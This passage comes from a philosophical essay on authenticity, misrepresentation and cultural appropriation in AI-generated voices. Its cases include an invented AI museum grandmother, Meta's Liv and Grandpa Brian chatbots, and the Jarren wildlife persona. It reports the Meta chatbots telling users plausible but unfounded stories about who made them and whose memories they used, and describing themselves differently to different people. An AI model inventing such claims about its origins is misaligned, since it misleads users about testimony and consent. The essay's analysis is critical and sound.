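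Integrity is harder to establish. Bicknell (2023), in *Cover Versions*, argues that musicians who perform another culture's music have a duty to acknowledge the tradition, not to misrepresent it and sometimes to promote it. She says promotion can be as simple as telling listeners where to hear more. A chatbot could easily do that by naming a few singers after a blues lyric. But Rudinow looked for signs of the performer's own attitude, to distinguish a real stance from posturing. If a developer trains a model to thank its sources every time, the thanks are mostly evidence of the company's policy.

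Initiation is even harder for a model. Rudinow describes ethnicity as a matter of acceptance by a community, and he thinks outsiders can sometimes gain enough acceptance to join the community of blues players. Johnny Otis earned his place among people who knew him and could have turned him away. A community could adopt a model as its own, but a model does not gain that acceptance by becoming more fluent.

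Every version of the experiential argument also applies to a model. Rudinow defended white singers by pointing out that young Black singers were remote from the Delta too. A model is just as remote from the Delta, and it has also never owed rent, had an unfaithful lover or been hungover. When it writes "I woke up this morning", the line can only work as a song lyric, because the model has no such experience to report.

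In a paper summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bicknell compares singing to acting. Audiences know that singers perform material they haven't lived, and they judge whether a song suits the singer's public persona, which includes race, gender, age and whatever people know of the singer's history. By this standard, Johnny Cash, who recorded "Hurt" in the last year of his life, was more authentic than Trent Reznor, who wrote it. But Cash's persona was powerful partly because he really was an old man near death. A company can write a language model's persona to suit any material, so the audience can no longer learn anything from how well the voice matches the story.

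### Four things an audience may believe

Authenticity is therefore not a very practical standard for a model. It is easier to ask what people will believe after the performance and whether those beliefs are true. The disagreement over the blues suggests four kinds of belief that a fluent voice can create, though Rudinow didn't divide the question this way.

People may form a belief about who wrote a text. Someone reading a monologue in Cockney, the working-class dialect of east London, will probably assume that a person wrote it, and perhaps that the writer was Cockney.

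Listeners may also draw conclusions about the speaker's life from the style. The reprint of Rudinow's paper opens with a recollection by Darryl McDaniels of Run-DMC, the rap group that toured the American South with the Beastie Boys in 1986. McDaniels had worried that the Black audience would walk out on the white group, but the crowd loved them. He thought this was because they weren't trying to be Black rappers and rapped about things they knew, such as skateboarding and hamburgers. The Beastie Boys used the style without suggesting anything false about how they had lived.

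A performance can give people ideas about the group as a whole, such as what its members believe, how they talk or what they sing to their children. The title "Pygmy Lullaby", for example, wrongly attributed a Solomon Islands song to Central Africa. Finally, listeners may assume that somebody authorised the performance, especially when it comes from a museum, a charity or a government, because they expect such institutions to have asked permission.

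Fluent imitation becomes misrepresentation when it leads people to a false belief on any of these four points, even if nobody intended it and not everyone is fooled. How many people are fooled matters, as does whether those responsible could have foreseen it.

Skill affects the four points differently. Bicknell imagines Etienne, a European amateur whose band plays every blues song with the same driving beat, which makes the songs sound like rock. She thinks incompetent performers risk giving people a poor idea of the tradition, but doubts that Etienne does much harm, because his listeners already know the blues and can tell that he isn't a professional. If Etienne improved, his audience would get a better idea of the blues, but they might also start to assume false things about him. A more fluent model may likewise give a truer picture of how a group talks while making it easier to believe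 that a member of the group is talking.

The conventions of fiction prevent some of these beliefs. Readers of a novel know "I" is a character, so they don't conclude that the author lived through the plot, but they may still believe what the novel implies about the character's people. Winsby mentions films and television programmes that showed Native Americans in ceremonial dress and talking about "the Great Spirit", without showing when or why anyone would do so. Viewers knew they were watching actors, but many still got a distorted idea of Native cultures. Winsby adds that such mixed messages can also lead the group's younger members to misunderstand their heritage.

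Parody is similar, except that it depends on the audience knowing the original. Someone who has never met a Baptist preacher may take an exaggerated one for an accurate portrait. Labelling an imitation, such as a poem "in the style of" a named tradition, prevents most mistakes about who wrote it but implies that the style is roughly right.

None of this requires a performance to copy the past exactly. Bicknell asks only that performers not misrepresent a tradition, because traditions change and it is hard to say which part of the past anyone should be faithful to. A musician who gives the blues a new beat doesn't misrepresent anything if listeners understand that the beat is new.

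### A grandmother in a museum

Suppose a museum displays objects from northern Malaita, where Afunakwa sang "Rorogwela". Visitors press a button and hear an old woman's voice say that she is a Baegu grandmother, that her mother sang her a lullaby, and that Baegu mothers always play water-splashing games with their babies as they sing it. The woman does not exist. A language model wrote the script, and the audio comes from a voice generator. The water games are from Central Africa, and the model connected them with the lullaby because Deep Forest put both on the same album. The museum has not contacted anyone on Malaita.

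This table shows whether a typical visitor's beliefs would probably be true in seven versions of the exhibit.

| Version | Who made it | What the speaker has lived | What Baegu people do | Who authorised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | False | False | False | False |
| Label: "AI-generated voice" | Partly false | Probably false | False | False |
| Label: "Invented character, written and voiced by AI. No Baegu people took part." | True | True | False | True |
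| No label, but in the third person | Partly false | No belief | False | Unclear |
| No label, water games removed | False | False | True | False |
| No label, script corrected and approved by Baegu women | False | False | True | True |
| Label: a named Baegu woman's own story, in a synthetic voice that she requested | True | True | True | True |

The unlabeled exhibit misrepresents on every point. A short label helps less than one might hope. Documentaries often disguise a real witness's voice, so visitors who read "AI-generated voice" may conclude that a real grandmother told the story and a computer only read it aloud.

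The fuller label prevents that mistake by telling visitors that there is no grandmother and that nobody on Malaita agreed to anything. The exhibit still misrepresents the Baegu, though, because what the character says about the water games is wrong and visitors go home believing it.

Changing "I" to "Baegu mothers" removes the false life story, even without a label. The text is then an ordinary museum commentary with a mistake in it. The museum is at fault for not checking it, much as it would be if a careless curator had written it. Some visitors might want to know that a model wrote the text, but they wouldn't think they had heard from a Baegu woman. They might assume that the museum had consulted someone, depending on what they expect of museums.

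In the fifth version, the grandmother is back and everything she tells visitors about Baegu customs is correct. The exhibit is still a misrepresentation because visitors believe that she remembers these customs and agreed to speak to them. A factual check would find nothing wrong, even though visitors would be treating invented memories as testimony. Developers are likely to produce more cases like this as models improve.

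When Baegu women approve the script, they make it more accurate and give the museum the permission that visitors already assumed it had. But the grandmother is still invented, and a visitor who asks to meet her will be disappointed. This version still misrepresents the speaker, though less seriously, and a line identifying her as a character would fix it.

The last version misrepresents nothing, even though visitors never hear a human voice. A woman has told her own story and chosen not to let strangers hear her speak. Visitors could still wrongly assume that every Baegu family is like hers, but they might do the same after meeting her in person. The synthetic voice was therefore not the problem with the earlier versions.

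### How labels change judges' minds

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how much labels affect people's judgements of style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book from 1947 that retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 different ways. They took thirty of the retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation, including one in Cockney, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each from a one-line instruction. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of the two versions better matched the named style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels.

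Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3 per cent of the time. They chose it 47.8 per cent of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5 per cent when they were swapped, a difference of 13.7 points. For the AI judges the difference was 34.3 points. Haverals and Martin got similar results from the AI judges when they used plainer labels or described the author as "an award-winning AI", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the effect.

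The Cockney passage produced one of the largest shifts in the AI judges' choices. Wright spelled out the accent so thoroughly that readers almost have to say the words aloud, while GPT-4 mostly added words like "bloke" and "geezer" to ordinary English. The judges chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39 when the labels were correct and 35 times when they were swapped. Their explanations changed too. One model dismissed GPT-4's text as "standard English with occasional slang" when it was correctly labeled, and another called Wright's version "caricatured" when the labels were swapped.

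Human judges shifted by only 11.6 points on the Cockney passage. Haverals and Martin suggest that people are less willing to redefine what authentic dialect sounds like, but only about 31 people judged each style under each set of labels, and chance could produce a difference of that size. On the passage in a West Indian voice, people shifted by 31 points, one of the three largest human shifts in the study. That figure may also be partly luck, since the largest of thirty noisy results usually overstates the real effect. The 39 AI judgements are not independent, because they came from 13 models answering three times each, but a change from 9 to 35 is hard to dismiss.

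Another exercise let the judges check their answer, because it called for a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case *e*. Wright's version never used the letter, while GPT-4's used it nine times. Most people preferred Wright's version whichever labels they saw. The AI judges treated GPT-4's mistakes much more leniently when the text was labeled as human-written, and one praised the text for "effectively omitting" the letter. For people, at least, labels may matter most when they can't check the text themselves, and outsiders usually can't check another group's speech.

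This supports Rudinow's view that authenticity depends on a relationship to a source, since the same words seemed more or less authentic depending on who had supposedly written them. It also shows that judges may reward the wrong relationship. The "human" label, which named Queneau and his translator, gave no reason to think that a Cockney had written the passage, but it still changed what the models counted as good Cockney. Developers who use AI judges to check whether a model's dialect is convincing should therefore hide the author's identity, and preferably ask native speakers as well.

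Haverals and Martin asked only which passage fitted the style, so their study doesn't show what readers believed about a speaker's life or permission. A museum could find out more directly by asking visitors, as they leave, whether the grandmother is real and who wrote her words.

### Liv and Jarren

In January 2025, WUSF (2025) carried an interview with the *Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah about Liv, a chatbot with its own account on Meta's social networks. Liv's profile described a "proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Neowin's *Meta nukes 'Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller' AI account* reported that the account was labelled "AI managed by Meta" in grey text. Readers who noticed the label could tell that Liv was not a real mother. But the profile still presented a Black mother's point of view, and a reader might easily have assumed that Black women had helped create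 it.

When Attiah asked about that, according to Fortune (2025), which calls the account "Liz", the chatbot replied that ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man had created it, and described the lack of Black creators as a "pretty glaring omission given my identity". A language model doesn't normally have access to its developer's staff list, and it can produce a plausible admission as easily as a plausible denial, yet many people took the reply as a confession. EDGE Media Network's *Meta's AI Chatbots, Now Being Deleted, Included a 'Black Queer Momma'* calls Liv's admissions suspect for good reason, since Attiah had also found that Liv described itself differently to different people. The conversation shows that users can't find out who worked on Liv by asking the character. Meta removed the account after the criticism.

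Another of Meta's characters, Grandpa Brian, went further. GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this* reports that the character told a CNN journalist it was based on interviews with retirees at a New York non-profit. That answer encourages users to think that real retirees contributed their memories and agreed to their use. Liv's grey label would not help here, because a user can know that Brian is a machine and still believe that the retirees exist. A company that has interviewed people should say so itself, where others can check.

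Jarren, the AI-generated Aboriginal wildlife presenter known as Bush Legend, is harder to judge because his videos are mostly about animals. His creator, Keagan Mason, charges subscribers 3.49 dollars a month. Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind ‘digital blackface’ controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026) reports that Mason told the *New Zealand Herald* he had always clearly labelled the videos as digital and was telling wildlife stories, not speaking for any culture. Asked whether he was South African, as overseas media had reported, he said he was a New Zealander and had lived in New Zealand for more than thirty years.

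Mason partly disclosed the use of AI. Net FM's *Jarren is hailed the 'Indigenous Steve Irwin'* quotes the account's description, which said that the page "uses AI-generated visuals to share wildlife stories for education and awareness". Live Science adds that some of the videos had an AI watermark or mentioned AI in the caption. But a viewer could read "AI-generated visuals" and assume that a real presenter had used software to add the crocodiles. Mason's other phrase, "digitally created", is too vague to correct that assumption because it applies to almost every video on the internet.

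Reporters have written that most of Jarren's followers seem to think he is real. They appear to have based this on comments, since none mentions a survey. One Facebook user told Jarren he had the same "wonderful energy" as the late Australian presenter Steve Irwin and that his voice was great to listen to. People sometimes talk to fictional characters like that, but other commenters asked how close he was to the animals, which makes sense only if a real person was there.

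Presenters communicate through appearance and music as well as words. Mason's best defence, that Jarren can't be wrong about Aboriginal people because he makes no statements about them, is therefore too narrow. In Live Science, Tamika Worrell points out that Jarren wears ochre and cultural jewellery, which the software generated without any of the practices that give them meaning. Viewers who don't know this may think the designs are real. Worrell also told the *Herald* that the persona and the yidaki, or didgeridoo, music were an attempt to create cultural authority. Viewers seem more likely to trust a fact about snakes when the speaker appears to come from a people who have lived among those snakes for thousands of years, and even if the fact is correct, they are mistaken about where it came from.

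### Is disclosure enough?

A label helps only people who see it. Liv's label was in small grey text, and Jarren's fullest label was on a profile page that viewers didn't need to open. Worrell asks whether the average person scrolling through videos would ever click through to read it. An on-screen notice throughout the video or a spoken introduction would work better, particularly when people copy the video and share it elsewhere.

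Disclosure also has to correct the belief that is false. A "Made with AI" label only partly identifies who made the words, and it leaves out whether the story came from a real person, whether the customs are accurate and whether the group approved. The fuller label in the museum example took only a few seconds to read and made clear that the grandmother was invented and that no Baegu people had taken part, but visitors still believed in the water games. A similar label for Jarren might name Mason, call the character invented and state whether any Aboriginal people were involved.

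Mason might reply that such a notice would spoil the videos. If it did, that would be fairly good evidence that much of their appeal depended on viewers not knowing what it disclosed. It wouldn't be conclusive, since a novelist could also complain about a reminder on every page that the story was invented. But novel readers already know the story is invented, while Jarren's viewers often seem unaware of what the notice would disclose.

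Even a complete label may not change what people conclude about the group. Winsby's film audiences knew they were watching fiction, but the films still distorted their ideas about Native Americans. In Haverals and Martin's study, people who knew which passage was GPT-4's still thought it the better match nearly half the time. GPT-4's version may often have been as good, so these readers weren't deceived. But this result means that a warning about the author won't make people reject a convincing portrait, so its publisher still has to make sure it is accurate.

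Some complaints about Jarren would remain even if Mason labelled every frame perfectly, because they don't depend on viewers believing anything false. Peter Lucas-Jones, who runs the Māori media company Te Hiku Media, told the *Herald* that anyone outside an Indigenous group who makes content based on it must engage with its people. He allowed that Mason's intentions might be good, but added that "it's not their story to tell". Worrell argues that any money from such characters should go to the communities they draw on.

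## Can an accurate imitation still wrong the group?

Peter-Lucas Jones's complaint that Jarren was not an outsider's story to tell would still apply even with a perfect label. The museum's invented Baegu grandmother helps show what this complaint amounts to. The museum could keep its fullest label, which says that AI wrote and voiced her and that no Baegu people took part, and replace the water games with customs that a specialist has checked. Visitors would then leave believing nothing false about the speaker or the Baegu. If the exhibit still wronged people on Malaita, it would do so in some way other than misrepresentation.

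Popular music has a real case of this kind. Aesthetics for Birds (2018), a website about the philosophy of art, describes the Australian rapper Iggy Azalea as mimicking the voice of Southern Black women, who seldom get a chance in the music industry. Azalea made no secret of being a white Australian, so her critics were not accusing her of deception. The article discusses whether the problem is offence or harm. Other philosophers have explained it in terms of intimacy and ownership.

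### Harm and offence

An outsider's imitation can harm a group by taking work from its members or by making them look ridiculous. The philosopher Erich Hatala Matthes describes a subtler harm, which Carnegy-Arbuthnott (2025) summarises in *Cultural Appropriation and Group Ownership Claims*. Audiences tend to believe members of dominant groups too readily and members of marginalised groups too little. When an outsider portrays a marginalised group correctly, the outsider gains more credibility, and the group's own members may find it harder to be heard. The museum's grandmother could easily have this effect, because if she answers questions about Malaita pleasantly all day, the museum has less reason to invite a Baegu speaker and visitors have less reason to look for one.

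More generally, Matthes holds that appropriation is wrong when it worsens oppression or manifests it. Nguyen and Strohl, in *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups*, agree about appropriation that worsens oppression, but point out that this harm is hard to demonstrate and that people often object without evidence of it. They find "manifests" too broad, because a member of a dominant group who accepts a good job offer may also manifest oppression. If Matthes means exploitation, someone has to decide which borrowings are exploitative. David Bowie's version of soul music could look like a white star profiting from Black invention, yet some Black writers have held him up as a model of how to borrow.

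They also argue that Matthes cannot explain why people object to borrowed hairstyles but almost never to borrowed farming methods, even though oppressed groups have invented both. This objection seems less serious, because a hairstyle or a way of talking brings its originators to mind, so borrowing it can change how others see them. A way of terracing hillsides does this much less. The lack of evidence for Matthes's idea is a bigger problem, especially for models. A researcher could test it by giving people a chatbot's account of a custom, then a group member's different account, and asking which they believe.

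James O. Young, another philosopher, focuses on profound offence, which strikes at someone's moral sensibilities and doesn't just annoy them. According to Nguyen and Strohl, Young treats widespread profound offence as a reason to think an act wrong, and as a decisive reason if members of the group largely agree and no important consideration counts against it. One of Young's examples is *Justice*, a George Southwell mural in British Columbia's Parliament Buildings that shows an Indigenous person before a colonial judge. Colonial judges did try Indigenous people, so the offence doesn't depend on a factual error.

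However, Dodd (2021) points out in *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness* that people can take offence unreasonably. They may misread what someone did or why. Most symbols are also less clear than Southwell's mural, and Indians disagree about whether foreigners in saris are insulting or complimenting them. Offence is also a limited guide to whether chatbots wrong a group, because their conversations are mostly private. A company could reduce offence by keeping its imitations away from the people imitated, but that would hardly make the imitations more acceptable.

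### Love letters and lullabies

Nguyen and Strohl want to explain why a group's request might deserve respect even when nobody can point to a harm. They begin with a couple's love letters. Outsiders should not read the letters without the couple's permission, but the couple may keep them secret, read them to friends or publish them for money. Someone who copied the letters without asking could not defend himself by saying that his copy was accurate.

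Nguyen and Strohl extend the idea of intimacy from couples to groups. They borrow from the philosopher Julie Inness, who holds that an act is intimate when it gets its meaning and value from love, liking or care. By analogy, they call a group's practice intimate when it expresses or strengthens the members' sense of a common identity, even if the members don't know one another. They quote Ana Maria Gonçalves, who writes about head wraps among Brazilians of African descent. When two wearers meet, each knows without a word that the other understands what they have gone through to wear the wraps. Appropriation claims are requests that outsiders leave something alone. This kind of intimacy would explain why people make them about hair, songs and slang, but hardly ever about Japanese methods of packing food for vending machines.

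Such requests can be independently grounded claims or expressive claims. A woman who tells people not to touch her because contact gives her hives is making an independently grounded claim, which depends on a fact that someone could check and fails if that fact is false. "Please don't touch me" is an expressive claim, which needs no supporting fact because the speaker's wish is itself the reason. Other considerations can outweigh an expressive claim, but it can't be debunked. If a Baegu woman told the museum that its exhibit was putting children off learning from their grandmothers, the museum could investigate. If she said "please don't imitate our grandmothers", it would be a mistake to ask her for data, because her request wouldn't depend on any.

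Nguyen and Strohl think a group can decide which of its intimate practices outsiders may copy, just as a couple can. Nguyen and his wife have private nicknames for each other and a comic dance for cheering each other up. Whether their friends may copy these depends only on what the couple decides, and there is no answer until they decide. Large groups seldom vote on such things, so Nguyen and Strohl accept an approximation, in which a considerable number of members say the same thing and few dissent.

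A group that can close a practice to outsiders can also open it to them, so Nguyen and Strohl reject a blanket ban on borrowing from oppressed groups as firmly as they reject unrestricted borrowing. They imagine Eleanor, a French woman who sees another French woman online wearing a Vietnamese garment and condemns her in a blog post without finding out what Vietnamese people think. Eleanor has presumed to speak for a group she doesn't belong to.

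Under this theory, a group's request can be outweighed. An atheist tourist commits a breach of intimacy by taking Communion after the priest has asked non-Catholics not to, but a comedian who mocks the Mass may have a good enough reason. Requests from oppressed groups count for more, because such groups have had less control over their own affairs. The practice must also be distinctive. If the couple's dance were the Electric Slide, a well-known line dance, they would have no right to stop their friends from doing it. This requirement limits claims about speech, since much of any dialect is shared with other dialects, and African American speakers, for example, could hardly ask everyone else to give up *ain't*.

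### Can a group be wrong about its own intimacy?

Dodd agrees that intimacy can give outsiders a reason to hold back, but denies that the group's decision settles whether outsiders have breached that intimacy. In one example, Nancy has decorated her house with concrete floors, brass-coloured radiators and junk-shop curiosities, and feels that it expresses who she is. Her friend Zadie copies it. Nancy is offended, but Dodd thinks she has lost nothing, because her house means exactly what it did before.

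In Dodd's view, outsiders breach a group's intimacy only if they make a practice less able to hold the group together. Members can be mistaken about that. For example, they may not have noticed that an old custom no longer unites them, or they may misjudge the borrower's motives. In 2020 the singer Adele wore her hair in Bantu knots, an African style, to mark the day on which London's Notting Hill Carnival would have begun. Many people criticised her online, but the Black MP David Lammy replied that she had grown up in Tottenham and understood the carnival's tradition of dressing up. Dodd suspects that Adele meant it as solidarity. If she did, her critics would have been wrong even if the whole group had agreed with them.

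Dodd also explains the love letters differently. He says the couple decides who reads them because the couple owns them, whereas nobody owns a hairstyle. But this doesn't cover another of Nguyen and Strohl's examples, in which someone repeats what a friend said in a dark and unguarded moment. The friend doesn't own those words, and the friendship may survive, yet most people would call repeating them a betrayal. Dodd is more convincing when he says that a wish is not enough by itself, since Nancy's wish gives Zadie little reason to rip out her radiators. The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems, because Dodd calls a group's wishes an extremely good guide to whether a breach has occurred. A software company would need remarkable evidence to conclude that it understood Baegu lullabies better than the Baegu do.

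Matthes raises a different objection, that the Ku Klux Klan has intimate practices too. Nguyen and Strohl answer that other considerations drastically outweigh the Klan's wishes. Dodd says those wishes have no weight in the first place. He argues that the Klan's intimacy grew out of a desire to oppress other people, so it is like a forged £50 note, which looks right but has the wrong origin.

In *New Objections to Cultural Appropriation in the Arts* (2021), Young argues that neither Matthes nor Nguyen and Strohl have shown appropriation to be *often* objectionable, which leaves open that it sometimes is. According to Carnegy-Arbuthnott, Young thinks Nguyen and Strohl slip from intimacy to privacy. A stranger who reads love letters learns something the couple had kept hidden, but hairstyles and songs are usually already public. Nguyen and Strohl say they are not claiming a right to privacy,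 but Young's objection still weakens the analogy with love letters. It also applies to much of the text in training data, which people posted where anyone could read it.

Carnegy-Arbuthnott also objects that an expression can keep its meaning for the people who share it even when outsiders use it. She calls her husband "babe" and doesn't mind that millions of strangers call their partners the same, but she would mind if he used it for someone else. Similarly, a Baegu mother's lullaby can mean just as much to her child while a machine in Europe sings the same tune. Carnegy-Arbuthnott allows one exception, where outsiders use a style so much that members can no longer tell who means it.

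### Ownership as a remedy

Carnegy-Arbuthnott thinks "don't use that, because I say so" sounds like something an owner would say, and she tries to justify it as a claim of ownership. She starts from people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. Property rights sometimes protect this interest. In continental Europe, for example, artists have a legal right to object if someone distorts their work, partly because the work expresses who they are.

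She accepts that no group could own a style in a fair society, because copying a style doesn't stop its originators from using it and everyone benefits from the freedom to borrow. Oppression changes the balance when three things are true. The style must be important to the group's identity and distinctive of it. Outsiders' use of such things must have helped create conditions in which members have little control over how others see them. Those conditions must also make it hard for members to win an argument about harm. Members can then say "don't use that, it's ours" without proving that a particular imitation did harm. Because disbelief is part of their problem, a rule that required them to convince people each time would help them little. Unlike the proprietary argument about the blues, this one doesn't depend on who invented the style.

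The resulting ownership is fairly weak, because outsiders may use the style until a member objects. Carnegy-Arbuthnott compares it to land law in Scotland, where the public has a general right of access to private land. She also points out a more serious weakness in her theory, which is that if one member objects and another approves, each undermines the other's control. She concludes that a claim succeeds only if all the members who know about the use agree, and that this is likely only in small, local settings. Her theory therefore gives a group less protection the more widely an imitation spreads. A few Baegu visitors might successfully object to something at a village fair, but they could hardly do so against a chatbot used all over the world, since some Baegu person somewhere would probably be glad of it.

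### The case for borrowing

*‘Cultural Appropriation’. Questions About a Concept* (Gutmann, 2026), by a legal philosopher, rejects the language of appropriation and calls accusations of it a form of private censorship. Gutmann argues that cultures are mixtures, that their members quarrel over what they mean, and that traditions often preserve some members' power over others. Anyone who protects "the" culture of a group may therefore be taking sides within it. Gutmann thinks some of the conduct that draws these accusations is wrong, but he wants critics to name the actual fault. They might find little fault to name in the corrected museum exhibit.

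Thierbach-McLean (2025), in *Reconciliation or Segregation?*, worries that objections to appropriation revive the racial categories they oppose by implicitly treating whiteness as the standard for judging every other form of expression. A chatbot company that wanted to offer African American English only to Black users would have to police identity, either by asking customers for their race or by guessing it from their messages.

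There is also evidence that many people welcome cultural exchange. *Delineating the boundaries between genuine cultural change and cultural appropriation* (2023) reports that members of majority groups mostly give egalitarian reasons for adopting minority customs, and that minorities don't object in principle. The paper relies on borrowers' accounts of their own motives, which may be too flattering. But its finding about minorities fits the reaction of Hardja Susilo, who was honoured that Americans wanted to play gamelan.

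A developer could try to avoid the dispute by making its models speak only mainstream English, but that would hurt the groups it is supposed to protect. A Black novelist would get no help with her characters' dialogue, and a man who wanted to write his grandmother's eulogy in the family's speech would get it back in mainstream English. *Rejected Dialects* found that reward models already push models toward mainstream English. A company that imposed such a rule without consulting anyone would be acting much like Eleanor.

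### What speakers want from an assistant

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react when an assistant uses their own group's speech. The researchers recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang in the United States. Each participant watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about them, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. One simulated assistant offered help in standard English and another in the participant's own variety. The researchers left the answers out of the suggestions so that participants had to decide whether to rely on an assistant from its manner alone.

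The table shows which assistant did better on each measure, according to the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the variety. The numbers are differences measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on its suggestions | Standard English (0.12) | No clear difference |
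| Trust | Standard English (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard English (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Less frustration | Standard English (0.21) | Standard English (0.245) |
| Feeling of social contact | No clear difference | Queer slang (0.23) |
| Overall preference | Standard English (0.44) | No clear difference |

Basoah and colleagues had expected people to prefer assistants that talked like them. They suggest that African American English speakers may have felt that the assistant was intruding on Black cultural space. At least one participant did, and disliked AI talking this way, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". But the researchers tagged only 1.4 per cent of this group's comments as complaints of disrespect. Participants far more often called the standard English assistant easy to understand (15.6 per cent of comments) or mentioned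 its formality (11.6 per cent). Many seem simply to have wanted a businesslike assistant for a quiz.

Some of that preference may come from stigma. One participant said that the standard English assistant sounded like "an intelligent being" and that the other didn't know how to speak proper English. Taking such answers at face value would build an old prejudice into the product, but ignoring them would mean telling Black users what they ought to want.

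The queer slang speakers were more divided. About a third of their comments expressed pleasure at the slang, including "I enjoy being called diva!", while 5.3 per cent called it disrespectful and 7 per cent found it exaggerated. The exaggeration is not surprising, because the researchers produced the slang by having GPT-4 imitate RuPaul and other drag celebrities. One participant objected that even people who use such slang don't talk like that constantly. For both varieties, the researchers used only phrases that at least four out of five checkers recognised. The imitations were therefore passable, but participants might have reacted differently to a better one.

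These results support Nguyen and Strohl on one point. Both groups have faced discrimination and value their way of talking, but they reacted differently to the same treatment, so a developer could not have inferred their wishes from their history of discrimination. Basoah and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because people often learn African American English at home as children but usually pick up queer slang later. But the experiment didn't measure attitudes to appropriation itself. Someone might dislike an assistant that talks to them in dialect and still be happy for a novelist to use it for dialogue.

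### Do good intentions help?

Intentions matter a great deal in everyday moral judgement, but their role in judgements of appropriation is less well understood, according to *I thought I was appreciating* (2026), which presents three studies of the question. Other experiments suggest that people pay close attention to harm. In *Moral Judgments of Outgroup Cultural Use* (Mosley and Solomon, 2026), participants rated people who adopted something from another group's culture as less moral than people who didn't. The more harmful they thought the behaviour was, the more harshly they judged it, and this held for both Black and White participants. In another study, people rated 157 scenarios, and how harmful or beneficial they thought the behaviour was predicted whether they judged it to be appropriation (*Perceptions of Harm and Benefit Predict Judgments of Cultural Appropriation*).

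The survey results give Matthes some support, at least as an account of what bothers people. They don't refute the intimacy theory, because participants may have seen ignoring a group's wishes as a kind of harm. A survey also can't settle whether an act is wrong.

People's judgment of cultural borrowing also depends on who is borrowing. Contexts' *crossing the cultural line* describes an experiment in which the sociologists Abraham Oshotse, Yael Berda and Amir Goldberg gave more than 2,500 people short stories, with varying details, about someone taking up another group's practice. According to Society Today's *Why Some Acts of Cultural Borrowing Spark Outrage*, they argue that people disapprove more when the borrower has high status or only a superficial connection to the culture, and that a borrower can devalue a culture even with good intentions. Eminem, who grew up poor, seems to have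 a better claim to rap than the upper-middle-class Macklemore. By that reasoning, a large AI company would draw especially strong disapproval.

Americans disagree about how much intentions matter. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology found that liberals saw more appropriation than conservatives did when a brand used a culture in its products. Liberals tended to worry about the imbalance of power, while conservatives were more likely to ask whether the brand meant well.

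### Who is borrowing when a model speaks?

Most of these theories assume that one person borrows, with one set of motives. With a language model, a developer collects the text and trains the model, a user writes the prompt, and the model produces the words. *Putting the Appropriator Back in Cultural Appropriation* (2021) argues that misappropriation involves agents who show disregard for a culture and its members. A model probably cannot show disregard in the relevant sense, but the developer and the user can.

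The user's attitude toward a group can differ from the developer's. A user who asks for a minstrel-show parody to post under a Black colleague's photograph shows contempt, whatever the developer intended. A developer that trains on songs a community has asked it to leave alone shows disregard, even if every user is respectful. The Black novelist who wants help with dialogue belongs to the group, so she isn't appropriating its voice. The company that supplies the dialogue may still be an outsider, and the participant who disliked the idea of a programmer who isn't Black was objecting to the company's role. Neither an honest label on the finished novel nor the novelist's good intentions would answer that objection.

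Scale matters differently in each theory. For Matthes, small effects add up, so a million individually harmless conversations could together make it harder for members to get a hearing. For Nguyen and Strohl, a group's request counts whether one person ignores it or a million do, though ignoring it a million times is presumably worse. Scale could matter even under Dodd's test, which is the hardest to fail. One imitator rarely stops a practice from binding a group together, just as Zadie's radiators did nothing to Nancy's house. But part of the value of slang, like that of Gonçalves's head wraps, is that members can recognise each other by it. If a popular assistant used the slang with everyone, it would be a much weaker sign of who was speaking online. Carnegy-Arbuthnott allowed for this exception, which few individual borrowers could ever bring about.

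Chatbots may not wear out Black slang. Television and pop music have spread it for decades, and its speakers have kept inventing more. Nobody has yet measured whether chatbots wear it out any faster.

Scale also affects how much we can reasonably expect a borrower to find out. Nguyen and Strohl call the woman in the Vietnamese garment presumptuous because she didn't look into what Vietnamese people thought, but an individual going to a concert can do little more than read a few articles and ask her friends. A company that presents a group's way of speaking to millions of people has the resources to ask the group properly.

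## Who has standing to judge?

Before a company can properly ask a group, it has to decide whose answer would count. Music scholars quarrelled over a similar question in June 2020, after the ethnomusicologist Danielle Brown published *An Open Letter on Racism in Music Studies* through My People Tell Stories. Brown had resigned from Syracuse University in 2014 and started the organization because she believed that "people of color need to tell and interpret their own stories".

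At her first conference of the Society for Ethnomusicology, the field's American professional body, Brown found it strange that mostly white scholars presumed to be authorities on cultures they did not belong to. She wrote that a society of mostly white scholars who mostly study people of colour can only be "a colonialist and imperialist enterprise". She also remembered when it was fashionable to say that people of colour could not be objective about their own cultures, although white authors had long written the books on Western music.

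Brown then asked whether people who had spent decades studying a culture had no right to teach and write about it. Her answer was "Not necessarily", but she wanted people of colour at the forefront until the field reached "some sort of equity". This would give people of colour temporary priority, but it wouldn't make each of them an authority on every tradition. Growing up in Brooklyn, as Brown did, doesn't teach someone gamelan. The words "their own" limit the claim to a person's own tradition, and Brown's first book was about her home.

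The society's president, Timothy Cooley, replied the same day that he believed Brown would find the society changed if she returned. Many members thought this dismissive, and he later apologised. About 500 ethnomusicologists signed a statement supporting Brown. The Scare Quotes, a coalition of queer ethnomusicologists and ethnomusicologists of colour, formed because its members thought the society had failed to respond. In August, eleven former presidents, including Gage Averill and Anne Rasmussen, who had both written about student ensembles, backed Brown's views. Cooley resigned in September after an advisory committee faulted him for acting without the rest of the elected board.

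Luis-Manuel Garcia, who drafted the statement of support, counted the people who responded to Brown on the society's mailing list in the first three weeks. Twenty-three were white, five were people of colour who were not Black, one was Black, and Garcia could not classify the other three. Most of the people discussing whether white scholars did too much of the talking were therefore white. The society also had trouble establishing who could answer Brown on its behalf, even though it had a constitution and elected officers, which most cultures lack.

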